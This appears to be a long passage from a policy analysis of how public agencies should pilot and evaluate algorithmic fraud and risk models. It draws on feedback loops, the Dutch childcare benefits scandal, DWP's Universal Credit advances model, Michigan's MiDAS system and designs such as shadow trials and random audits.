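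Let *θ* stand for a model's settings, and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of cases that arises when an agency uses that model. If ℓ(*z*; *θ*) is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a case *z*, its performative risk is its average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

Changing *θ* changes both the predictions and the cases. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its use produces, so retraining on that data doesn't change it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, and the stable and optimal models can differ.

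In an invented example, an office's model has a single setting, *θ*, the share of claims it predicts will be incorrect. A higher prediction leads to more checks, which deter incorrect claims, so the actual share is 0.4 − 0.5*θ*. If the office starts by predicting no errors, it finds that 40% of claims are incorrect. It retrains the model, predicts 40% and finds 20%. Further rounds give 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and the model settles at about 26.7%, where it is stable because its prediction is correct.

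If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and each outcome, with 1 for an incorrect claim and 0 for a correct one, the stable model's average loss is 0.196. A prediction of 32.5% has a lower average loss, 0.189, even though it overstates the error rate, which is then about 24%. The loss is lower because the extra checks make errors rarer and therefore easier to predict. Retraining would never lead the office to this model, because each round fits the latest data and ignores how the next prediction will affect errors.

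Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* measures how far the data move when the model changes, *β* measures how much the slope of the loss changes with the data and the model, and *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. In the example, *β* equals *γ* and *ε* is 0.5, so each round halves the distance to the stable model. If people reacted more strongly, so that the actual share was 0.6 − 1.2*θ*, the office's predictions would never settle. Starting from 25%, the office would find 30%, then 24%, then 31.2%, then 22.6%, with wider swings each time.

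A model can be stable, meaning that it fits the data it helped to create, without doing any good. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that using a model to decide medical treatment can harm a group of patients even though the model still ranks patients by risk just as well.

The same could happen in a job centre. Suppose 50% of people with long gaps in employment find work with coaching and 20% without it, while for everyone else the figures are 60% and 55%. A model trained when everyone had coaching will correctly predict 50% for the first group and 60% for the second. If the centre then saves money by coaching only the people with better prospects, the first group's rate falls to 20%. The centre has withdrawn help from the people who gained most from it, yet the model now separates the two groups better, because the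 gap between them has grown from 10 percentage points to 40.

An evaluator who compared the predicted 50% with the actual 20% would notice that something had changed. But if engineers treat the gap as an ordinary loss of accuracy and retrain the model, it will predict 20%, the prediction will come true, and the warning will disappear. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after its introduction has not changed any outcomes, and so was useless for making decisions. A department that requires a model's probabilities to stay accurate after rollout may therefore be favoring models that have no effect.

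### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, introduced a risk model in 2013 to flag applications that might be incorrect or fraudulent. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, the model used nationality as a risk factor and gave applicants without Dutch nationality higher scores. A civil servant had to review each flagged application but received no explanation of the score. When the system selected parents, the authority suspended their benefits and investigated them.

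Officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, most of them from low-income families and a disproportionate number from ethnic minorities. Some lost their jobs or homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Amnesty International describes a "discriminatory loop", in which the model adjusted itself based on past results without meaningful human oversight. If officials investigate more non-Dutch parents, they will find more errors among them, and a model that learns from those findings will appear to confirm the original suspicion. This is the same problem as the 600:400 split, except that nationality entered the model directly. A fixed model with the same risk factor would have singled out the same parents on its first day, so the loop can't explain all of the discrimination, and how much it added is uncertain.

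Some of the labels may have been wrong as well as selective. According to Amnesty International, the authority had to show that the system was efficient, which gave it an incentive to recover as much money as possible whether or not the accusations were true. If officials recorded false accusations as successes, even dividing errors by checks would have given the wrong error rate, because some of the recorded errors did not exist.

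Many of the worst harms came from the law and how officials enforced it. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the report of a Dutch parliamentary inquiry, describes an all-or-nothing approach. A parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. If she had received €10,000 and could not account for €200, she could owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. Officials also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence.

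The model did not set any of these rules, and officials also opened investigations without it. They sometimes investigated everyone who used a particular childcare agency. Amnesty International wants governments to ban the use of nationality and ethnicity in such risk scores. A ban would have removed one cause of the discrimination, but the model would still have sent some families into a process that could ruin them over a missing receipt.

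### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP's model for Universal Credit advances avoids the crudest of these faults. The department has used it since May 2022 as one of its responses to the earlier wave of fraud. Trained on the outcomes of past requests, the model estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. If the score is above a threshold, payment stops until a caseworker has reviewed the request. The caseworker doesn't see the score or know that the model chose the case, so the model can't confirm its own predictions by directly influencing the label. But according to the National Audit Office, the results of the reviews are used to improve the model, so it still affects the data it learns from.

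DWP's published figures for 2024–25 compare how often the model flagged different groups and how often those flags were correct, meaning that a caseworker refused the advance. The table compares each age group with people aged 35 to 44, and non-UK nationals with UK nationals. The last column is the product of the other two and shows the relative number of refusals per request the model scored.

| Group | Relative chance of a flag | Relative precision | Relative refusals per request |
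|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |

The model was almost three times as likely to flag people aged 55 to 65, and those flags were 42% less likely to be correct. It was 49 times as likely to flag people aged 66 or over, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well for older claimants as it should, and promised to retrain it. An analyst who looked only at refusals per request, in the last column, could wrongly conclude that people aged 55 to 65 deserve extra suspicion, though much of their higher count comes from the extra flags.

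The gap for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. The model flagged them more than twice as often, and its flags were about as accurate for them as for UK nationals. In the invented office, group A also had more checks than B and the same success rate, even though the true error rates were equal. But a group with more fraud could produce the same pattern, because the model selects the riskiest requests rather than a random sample from each group. To tell which explanation is right, DWP would need to know how much fraud the model misses in each group.

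DWP's fairness test is also lenient. A group passes if its chance of being flagged and the share of its flags that are correct are both higher, or both lower, than the comparison group's. Couples passed because both figures were lower than for single people. But couples were only 17% less likely to be flagged, while their flags were 76% less likely to be correct.

The IMA, a public body that protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model without further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). DWP had shown it classified evidence that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This is an important difference from the Dutch system, but other features can still produce a gap between nationalities, and DWP's figures show one. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens with protected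 rights were at no greater risk of disadvantage. This is hard to reconcile with the 2.27 figure for non-UK nationals as a whole, unless a needless flag does not count as a disadvantage. A flag usually delayed an approved advance by one day, and people may have had to find extra evidence.

#### How much fraud does the model miss?

*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a December letter to Parliament from DWP's most senior official, acknowledged that the department had no "formal random enquiry programme" for advances. DWP therefore could not say exactly what proportion of requests were fraudulent. It estimated the amount of fraud from wider fraud statistics, at £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and zero to £60 million for 2024–25. DWP says the model helped cut this fraud by more than half. The two ranges overlap so much that they do not show on their own that fraud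 fell at all, though other evidence might.

The model's direct contribution was small. In three years it led caseworkers to reject about 7,000 requests, which saved less than £5 million, while DWP paid out about £800 million in advances in 2024–25 alone. Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole with preventing much larger losses. The model may also deter fraudsters from applying, and its total would not include those savings. The National Audit Office found that DWP could not separate the cost of the model from its other spending on data analysis, so it is unclear whether the model saves more than it costs.

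DWP has something close to a random audit. It sends caseworkers a random sample of low-scoring requests, partly to find fraud that the model missed, and combines them "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-scoring ones. It reports that the model's flags are 2.9 times as likely to be correct as this combined sample. DWP presumably sampled the same percentage of each kind or reweighted the results. In an unweighted sample made up half of high-scoring requests, that half alone would give the sample at least half the model's precision, so the ratio could not exceed two.

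If so, DWP could use the sample to estimate how common fraud is among all requests and to check whether the model misses more of it in some groups. The sample may be too small for that, and DWP does not give its size. Caseworkers also give these requests the usual review before payment, which may miss well-prepared fraud that a full investigation would catch.

Trendall reported in April 2026 that DWP would describe the retraining in an effectiveness assessment. On 10 July, the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about that assessment, and the committee published the letter on 3 September. In October, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, and with what results for different groups. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for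 fraud investigation", and it gave no figures. The advances model is consistent with that statement because it refers requests to a caseworker for review.

### Why a short pilot cannot show a loop

A feedback loop needs at least two rounds. The system chooses cases, staff record the outcomes, and engineers retrain the system before it chooses again. A three-month pilot with a fixed model ends before the second round begins, so it provides no evidence about premise 6, however many cases it includes.

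Letting engineers retrain the model during the pilot would not help much. Suppose they trained it on 100,000 past checks and the pilot adds 600. The new labels would make up only 0.6% of the data and barely change the model. A national rollout with 100,000 checks a year would supply half the training data after one year and three-quarters after three.

The early shift is also hard to detect. In the example with error rates of 10% and 12%, one round reduced A's checks from 600 to 556, a drop that chance variation in the number of errors found could easily produce. During a pilot, other offices still choose cases the old way, so the department keeps receiving labels that the system did not influence. Those labels stop when the last office adopts the system.

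### Loops that correct mistakes

A system also improves by learning from results, so a rule against ever retraining it would preserve its original faults. If a model flags too many older people, caseworkers will find that most of the flagged requests are honest, and retraining on those results should lower older people's scores. This is a reasonable argument for DWP's plan.

Retraining corrects false flags much better than it corrects missed fraud. A false flag leads to a check that can reveal the mistake, but a fraudulent case with a low score goes unchecked, so the data contain nothing to correct it. Correcting false flags still depends on honest labels, which the Dutch authority had an incentive not to produce. It also depends on flags being less precise for one group than for another. DWP found almost no difference in precision between non-UK and UK nationals, so retraining on the flagged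 cases alone would give engineers no clear reason to change how often the model flags non-UK nationals.

Random audits supply the missing data, provided engineers weight the results properly. If staff check every high-scoring claim but only one in 200 of the others, each of those sampled claims has to count 200 times in training. Otherwise, low-scoring claims will be heavily underrepresented. With that much weight, a single unusual claim can change the results substantially. The number of audits an office needs depends on how common the errors are.

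DWP already checks claims at random elsewhere. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the department measures fraud and error in several benefits each year by statistical sampling, and estimated that it overpaid 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26. It also picks some of its Targeted Case Reviews at random, to check for new kinds of error. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose claims for those reviews. If DWP keeps the random reviews and trains the model on them as well as on the claims the model selects, it can see what the model misses. But it will also have to ask for bank statements from some honest claimants it has no reason to suspect, and staff doing random reviews will find fewer errors than colleagues working from the model's list. A manager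 under pressure to meet a savings target may see the random reviews as the easiest thing to cut.

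## Effects that appear only when everyone is covered

Premise 7 is that treating one person does not affect the outcome for another. Statisticians call it interference when it does, as when staff decide one claim late because they handled somebody else's first. A random review can show that a claim was decided wrongly, but not that it was delayed for this reason. A small pilot rarely reveals interference, and in a trial that compares people within one area, a loss for some people can look like a gain for the rest.

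### Moving up a queue

Suppose 100 people are waiting for a benefits office that decides ten applications a week. If it takes them in random order, the average wait is 5.5 weeks. The office then pilots software that checks applications for missing documents. Caseworkers take the checked applications first but work no faster than before.

| People with the software | Their average wait | Everyone else's average wait | Average for all 100 |
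|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.5 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 10 | 1 week | 6 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 50 | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 100 | 5.5 weeks | – | 5.5 weeks |

If the office gives the software to 10 or 50 of the 100 people waiting, chosen at random, they wait five weeks less than the others, so the trial shows a gain of five weeks. When everyone has the software, the gain is zero. Random selection doesn't prevent this error, because it makes the two groups alike only at the start, and the software then makes the group without it wait longer. In the pilot with 10 people, each of the other 90 waits only half a week longer, which nobody is likely to notice. To detect that delay, evaluators would need to compare the office with a similar one where nobody has the software.

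Interference can also make a system look worse than it is. If people correct their own claims after hearing that a neighbour was checked for fraud, using them as the comparison group will understate the benefit of the checks.

### Job-search help in France

The best evidence of this problem in a public service comes from France, where the government paid private agencies to help young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned each of 235 local job markets a share of eligible graduates to be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then randomly chose which eligible graduates in each area would get the offer.

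Among graduates who had no job at the start, those offered a place in the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job eight months later than neighbours who were not offered one. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas where nobody was offered a place. The offer therefore raised a person's chance of having a stable job by only about 0.4 points compared with having no programme in the area, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

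Only about a third of the people with an offer enrolled. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 who enrolled, 36 found a stable job because of the programme, and 48 of the roughly 2,300 others in the same areas failed to find one because of it. An ordinary trial within each area would have shown a gain of 57 jobs and no losses. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the programme destroyed jobs overall, but they provide no evidence that it created any. By twelve months, even the advantage of the people with an offer had disappeared.

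The evidence for the neighbours' loss is weaker than the figures suggest. The loss was statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it appeared among men but not women, for reasons nobody has firmly established. An official planning a rollout would most like to know whether the loss grows with the share of eligible graduates offered help, but the experiment found no clear trend. It had little chance of detecting one, because eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young job seekers. Even an area that offered help to three-quarters of these graduates reached only one young job seeker in seven. Crépon and colleagues also cite a study of a British programme for young unemployed people that found no significant effect on those outside it.

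The losses were largest where jobs were scarce. In the most competitive job markets, the neighbours' employment rate was 7.7 percentage points lower, according to *Job Placement and Displacement*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. This fits the explanation that people were competing for a limited number of vacancies. A department can check for the same kind of scarcity before it runs a pilot. If the number of nursery places is fixed, a tool that helps families apply will mostly change which families get them. A tool that helps people claim a cash benefit need not take money from anyone else, but applicants may still compete for caseworkers' time.

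### Smaller classes and the supply of teachers

A programme can also exhaust a resource that a pilot could obtain easily. In the late 1980s, an experiment in Tennessee found that much smaller classes in the early grades raised pupils' achievement. *Class Size and Student Outcomes* (Chingos, 2012) reports that at least 24 American states have since required or encouraged smaller classes. In the late 1990s, California spent more than $1 billion a year to cut early classes from 30 pupils to 20.

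A school with 600 pupils needs 20 teachers for classes of 30 and 30 teachers for classes of 20. One school can find ten more good teachers, perhaps by hiring them from nearby schools. By 1997–98, California had more than 1.6 million children in smaller classes. If all of them had moved from classes of 30 to classes of 20, the state would have needed about 27,000 more teachers, and its schools could not have filled those jobs by hiring from one another.

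Olson (1999), in *Slight Gains Found From Calif. Class-Size Program*, reported that an evaluation of those first years found a slight rise in achievement and a fall in teacher quality. Schools serving poor and minority pupils suffered most. Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, used yearly changes in class size to separate the two effects. Smaller classes raised mathematics and reading scores, but the growing share of teachers with neither experience nor full certification reduced the gain, particularly in schools with many disadvantaged pupils. In an earlier paper, they had found that worse teaching in schools with mostly Black pupils cancelled part, and in some cases all, of the benefit.

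Tennessee's result was correct, and California's pupils still gained from smaller classes. A pilot in a few California schools would not have revealed the drawback, because it would not have changed who was available to teach. A fraud department that needs hundreds of trained investigators at once faces much the same problem, as HMRC found when it had to use temporary staff.

### When mistakes reach the appeals team

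Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases a month in a pilot and gets 2% of them wrong. All 20 people appeal, and a small team can review 30 appeals a month. In a standard model of a queue, with appeals arriving at random and the team reviewing them one at a time, the average time from appeal to decision is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*),

where *λ* is the number of appeals that arrive in a month and *μ* is the number the team can review. Here that is 1/(30 − 20), or a tenth of a month. People get their money back in about three days, and officials could reasonably call the errors harmless.

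| Appeals a month | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3 days |
| 25 | 6 days |
| 29 | 1 month |
| 30 or more | keeps growing |

As appeals increase, delays rise slowly at first and then very fast. Going from 20 appeals to 29 makes the wait ten times as long.

A rollout to 100,000 cases a month at the same 2% error rate would produce 2,000 appeals a month. Even if the department made the team ten times as large, the team could review only 300 of them, so the backlog would grow by 1,700 a month. After six months the backlog would be 10,200, and a person who appealed then would wait almost three years.

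Long waits probably create extra work too, because people who hear nothing ring to ask what is happening. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about its first Child Benefit rollout, nearly one for every enquiry it opened. According to the National Audit Office's figures, the number of open enquiries rose about twelvefold from the week of 8 September 2025 to the week of 20 October, while weekly calls rose about twentyfold. A department that expected calls to grow only as fast as open enquiries would have had too few people to answer the phones.

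### One rule, the same mistake everywhere

Caseworkers make different mistakes, so if one office wrongly refuses someone, another may approve them. If every office uses the same rule, the second office will repeat the first one's mistake. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmland planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

Suppose 1,000 people who qualify for help each apply to three offices. In one version, each office's caseworkers decide independently and wrongly refuse 10% of them. In the other, all three offices use the same rule, which wrongly refuses 6%.

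| | Separate caseworkers | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 300 | 180 |
| People with at least one wrongful refusal | 271 | 60 |
| People refused by all three offices | 1 | 60 |

The rule is better by the first two measures, but it shuts 60 people out completely instead of one. A pilot in a single office would show only that wrongful refusals had fallen from 10% to 6%.

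*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses a related problem with two employers who hire from the same candidates. It proves that each employer can do better by using a shared algorithm, whatever the other does, but that together they can end up with worse hires than if both had relied on their own less accurate judgement. When they rank candidates independently, one employer may hire a good candidate whom the other wrongly passed over. Buying algorithms from different suppliers may not prevent shared mistakes. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems for text, images and speech, and found that systems of the same type all failed on some of the same cases.

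This research applies only partly to benefits. Employers compete for the best candidates, whereas one claimant's award need not prevent another's. Most claimants also have only one authority to apply to, so the second chance they lose is more likely to be an appeal or a new application judged by the same rule.

Human mistakes are not independent either, since caseworkers read the same guidance and the same incomplete files. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants have confusing records and a 30% chance of wrongful refusal at each office, while the rest have a 5% chance, the overall rate is still 10%. But on average, all three offices would wrongly refuse five or six people instead of one. This is still far fewer than under the shared rule.

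### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish benefit fraud. The system used fixed rules rather than machine learning. A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in one of the lawsuits that followed.

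MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage reports. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the software spread it evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. When MiDAS found a conflict, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. By default, it found anyone who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post, guilty of intentional fraud. The agency posted some questionnaires about benefits from years earlier to online accounts that people no longer had a reason to check. A claimant who denied any intent to deceive was still found guilty if she ticked "I needed the money" as her reason for thinking she was entitled to benefits.

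The software could then issue the finding, demand repayment with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and start taking tax refunds and wages. Staff could do most of these steps instead, but they used the same rules to decide whether a claimant had committed fraud. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty after she did not answer a questionnaire she said she had not seen.

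The often-cited 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from an early review of more than 20,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone (Associated Press, 2017). The complete review covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Approximate number reversed |
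|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Both percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all claims. Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so they might still have owed the overpayment, though not the penalty. The agency told the court that only about 14.8% of findings were potentially "auto-adjudicated", while its own review attributed 64% to the computer alone. The court noted that the parties used "auto-adjudicated" inconsistently.

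The table shows that having a person in the process did not prevent thousands of false accusations. It is unclear whether investigators halved the error rate, because they may have received different kinds of cases.

The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and judges fully upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them. Unlike the backlog, the error rate did not depend on scale. If 93% of findings were wrong, an official who properly rechecked 20 of them would have found about 19 mistakes.

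The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million class-action settlement, which a court approved in January 2024. About 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people whom the system had wrongly accused shared in it, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The state's Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015. Separately, the agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million after its reviews.

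### What gets better with scale

A pilot can also miss the advantages of scale. Mistakes too rare to appear in a pilot may be numerous enough in a national system for staff to see what they have in common. A single rule gives people with the same facts the same answer, wherever they live. A national appeals team with enough staff can work faster than many small teams with the same total capacity, because a busy week in one town often coincides with a quiet week in another.

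The most important advantage is that a department can correct a shared fault for everyone at once. When Michigan's examiners reviewed the old findings, they overturned every one that rested only on a claimant's failure to reply. If hundreds of caseworkers had each made different mistakes, the examiners would have had to search each file for errors.

Correcting a rule protects only people who file claims afterward. Michigan could stop its automated findings in a day, but it took another two years to finish reviewing the old ones. Some of the people it had accused had lost their homes.

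## Pilots that test each assumption

Michigan rechecked its fraud findings only after accusing tens of thousands of people. A department can do much of this checking before a wide rollout, but it needs several pilot designs, because a test that detects a broken data feed won't show whether caseworkers have stopped reading files.

### Shadow mode on every live case

Shadow mode tests premise 3, that the system receives the same kinds of cases and the same information in use as it did in testing. The system should score every case that arrives, including those that staff would never have suspected. The department can count the flags before anyone knows which claims are incorrect. If the system flags 12% of live claims and the plan assumed 4%, the rollout needs three times as many investigators as planned.

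Shadow mode can reveal serious faults. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a Toronto model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On past images it had an AUC of 0.90, meaning 90% of the time it ranked a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't. In a shadow trial from August to December 2020, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney.

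The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was that the model had learned from JPEG images and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images raised the AUC to 0.85. In a second shadow trial, a retrained model reached 0.91, though it still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. The clinicians treating the infants never saw these predictions.

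A shadow trial takes little extra work when the true outcome becomes known without investigation. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a test of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. The model ran on 1,052 admissions over six months, and each outcome was known when the patient went home. In fraud detection, someone has to investigate each case to learn the outcome, so a shadow trial without extra checks shows how many cases the model flags but not how accurate the flags are. Medical researchers often skip such checks too. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies and finds that most report technical measures, while far fewer describe checking the model's outputs against what was true of the patients.

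Waiting can also harm people the system might have helped. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness. During a year in shadow mode, 22 of them used homelessness services, about the share the researchers expected. Some people the model would have selected had never asked for rental assistance, received none and became homeless.

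Shadow mode can't test how people react to a system's output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British trial in which radiologists did not see the software's output. This removed any risk of automation bias, but it also meant the trial could not measure how much automation bias there would be once radiologists did see the output.

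### Hard sites, ordinary staff

To test premise 1, a department needs to run the pilot in offices where the system is likely to perform poorly, as well as in offices that are keen to try it. It could group offices by the features most likely to cause trouble, such as old record formats, high staff turnover or a nearby land border, and choose at random within each group. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a simpler version, a British pilot at four planning authorities selected to represent a range of settings.

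Suppose 5% of offices keep their records in an old format, and the department deliberately takes two of its ten pilot offices from that group. Each pilot office has the same number of flags, and precision is 15% in those two offices and 40% in the other eight. The pilot's raw precision is 35%, but weighting each group by its national share gives almost 39%. The department can use the weighted figure for its budget and the 15% to decide whether offices with the old format should have the system.

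Varied sites take longer to set up. In one of the school projects that Legara and colleagues describe, the team collected its first data and built an early model within two months. Extending data collection to more schools took over six additional months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at many sites. Even with varied sites, a department will miss any difficulty it did not think to list, so it should choose some of the offices at random from the whole country.

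The department has to run the pilot as it intends to run the rollout to test premises 2 and 5. In the Kenyan teacher experiment, the ministry did this by running its own version. HMRC could have tried its temporary staff and 73-question form on a few hundred claimants first. It would have had to hire the staff earlier and delay some savings, but far fewer families would have lost their payments by mistake.

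A pilot can create a realistic workload by using fewer caseworkers rather than more claimants. If caseworkers will each handle sixty flags a week after rollout, and the pilot produces 180 a week, three people should handle them instead of thirty. A reserve team should be ready to step in before any claimant waits too long for money. The pilot still can't reproduce a national shortage of investigators or test how carefully staff will read files in the third year.

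### Keeping the old process on a random share

A system can do well in a pilot and still be no better than the process it replaces. To compare the two, a department has to keep the old process running on a random share of cases, which Amsterdam did not do in its live pilot of Smart Check. Colorado's trial did this by withholding the score for about half the families, which also kept staff in practice at working without it.

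Suppose the old process finds an error in 30% of its checks and the new system in 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the office needs about 350 checks under each. If it uses the old process for only one check in ten, about 190 checks under the old process are enough, but the total rises from about 700 to nearly 1,900, so the pilot takes longer.

The office also has to maintain two sets of software and instructions, and some claimants will get the worse process, though nobody knows beforehand which process that is. If both groups wait in the same queue, the comparison can mislead for the reasons given under premise 7, so the department would have to compare whole areas instead, as in a randomised expansion.

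### How large a random audit should be

None of these comparisons reveals how many incorrect claims the system misses, so the department also needs a random audit. If *p* is the expected error rate and *E* the margin of error, the number of claims needed for 95% confidence is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*².

Estimating an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires a sample of 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 claims. The number is almost the same for a country with half a million claims as for one with five million. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the sample to about 7,300. The formula assumes that claims are drawn individually. Drawing 20 from each office instead, with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.05, would nearly double the number needed.

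If the system performs as in the first invented example, catching 80% of incorrect claims and flagging 6.3% of correct ones, the audit would find roughly this:

| | Incorrect | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 109 | 182 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 1,625 | 1,643 |
| Total | 91 | 1,734 | 1,825 |

The office can now estimate the false positive rate from the 109 wrong flags, and the share of errors the system catches from the 18 missed errors in the second row. The second estimate is much less certain because it rests on only 91 incorrect claims. The true share could be from about 71% to 87%, and estimating it to within five points would take about 4,900 audits.

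The system would have flagged 182 of these claims anyway, so the audit adds 1,643 checks. At £50 each, these checks cost about £82,000, while finding the 18 extra errors saves only £3,600 at £200 each. The audit also requires 1,625 people with correct claims to produce documents. The office can make this easier by continuing their payments during the audit.

HMRC had a good opportunity for such an audit. Its pilot began with a random sample of claimants but investigated only those whom the travel data matched, so it could not estimate how many parents had moved abroad without a match. Checking a few thousand of the unmatched claimants could have ruled out a large number of such parents, though it would not have given a precise estimate if they were rare.

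An audit depends on the quality of its labels. The auditors should not know which claims the system flagged, and they should not record an error just because somebody failed to reply. In child welfare, even a careful investigator can't always establish whether a child would have come to harm.

### Paying people to beat the system

Few people try to game a pilot, so a department that wants to test premise 4 before rollout has to pay people to do it. It could recruit welfare advisers, former investigators and claimants, and offer a bonus for every invented claim that gets through. If it explains the system's rules to a randomly chosen half of them, the difference in success rates between the two halves shows how much the system relies on secrecy. A similar test in the Kenyan app experiment exposed a weakness that a back-test would not have revealed.

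Such a test measures what people can do and what it costs them, but not how many will do it. If all 60 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three, and professional criminals may succeed more often than the testers. The department also has to protect the results, because they amount to instructions for fraud.

Engineers also try to make systems fail, using a different kind of test. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends stress-testing medical software on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before clinicians use it. These tests are worth doing, but they don't show how a system performs when people are trying to get a better score.

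The department should also repeat its random audit after the rules become known, perhaps at three, six and twelve months, because people need time to learn how to respond to them. Each audit should look for a sharp drop at the threshold like the one in Colombia. DWP's early assessment of fraud in Universal Credit advances came months before the fraud peaked.

### Switching the tool off and planting mistakes

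Withholding the score for some cases, as in Colorado, shows how much the score helps staff today, but not whether their unaided judgement has declined since the launch. To measure that, the department could give staff two sets of closed cases without scores, one before the launch and the other six months later. Half the staff should start with the first set and half with the second, so that an easier set doesn't look like a change in skill.

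Trainers can test whether staff notice mistakes by attaching deliberately wrong scores to closed cases. If staff catch 160 of 200 wrong scores, their detection rate is 80%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. Other staff should judge the same cases without a score, because people would get some of the cases wrong even without seeing a wrong score.

Deciding how many scores to falsify is the hard part. If one in five is wrong, staff will soon distrust them all, and the test will overstate how vigilant they are in ordinary work. If only 2% are wrong, the test needs 10,000 files to include 200 mistakes, which takes 5,000 hours at half an hour per file.

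Planting wrong scores in live cases would be more realistic and cheaper, but a falsely low score could leave a child in danger, and a falsely high one could send an investigator to a family's home. No department should do this where the harm could happen before anyone corrects the score. It might be acceptable in a routine benefit review if a second official, who has the right score, checks every decision before it takes effect. Switching the tool off can also do harm. Children in Colorado may have been worse off when their teams had no score, and withholding a tool becomes harder to justify once there is good evidence that it protects children.

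Staff are also subjects of these tests. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* that the people who use a system should count as study participants and might need to give consent. A department could tell staff that some test files contain wrong scores without saying which ones. This warning would make staff more careful than usual, so the result would probably be a best case.

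### A written list of changes

These results apply only to the process the department tested. Before the rollout, the department should list everything that will differ from the pilot and repeat the relevant test for each difference.

| What changes | Smallest useful new test |
|---|---|
| Data source, or the period it covers | A few weeks in shadow mode |
| Model, rule or threshold | Back-test, then shadow mode |
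| Staff, or the order of checks | A live trial in one or two offices |
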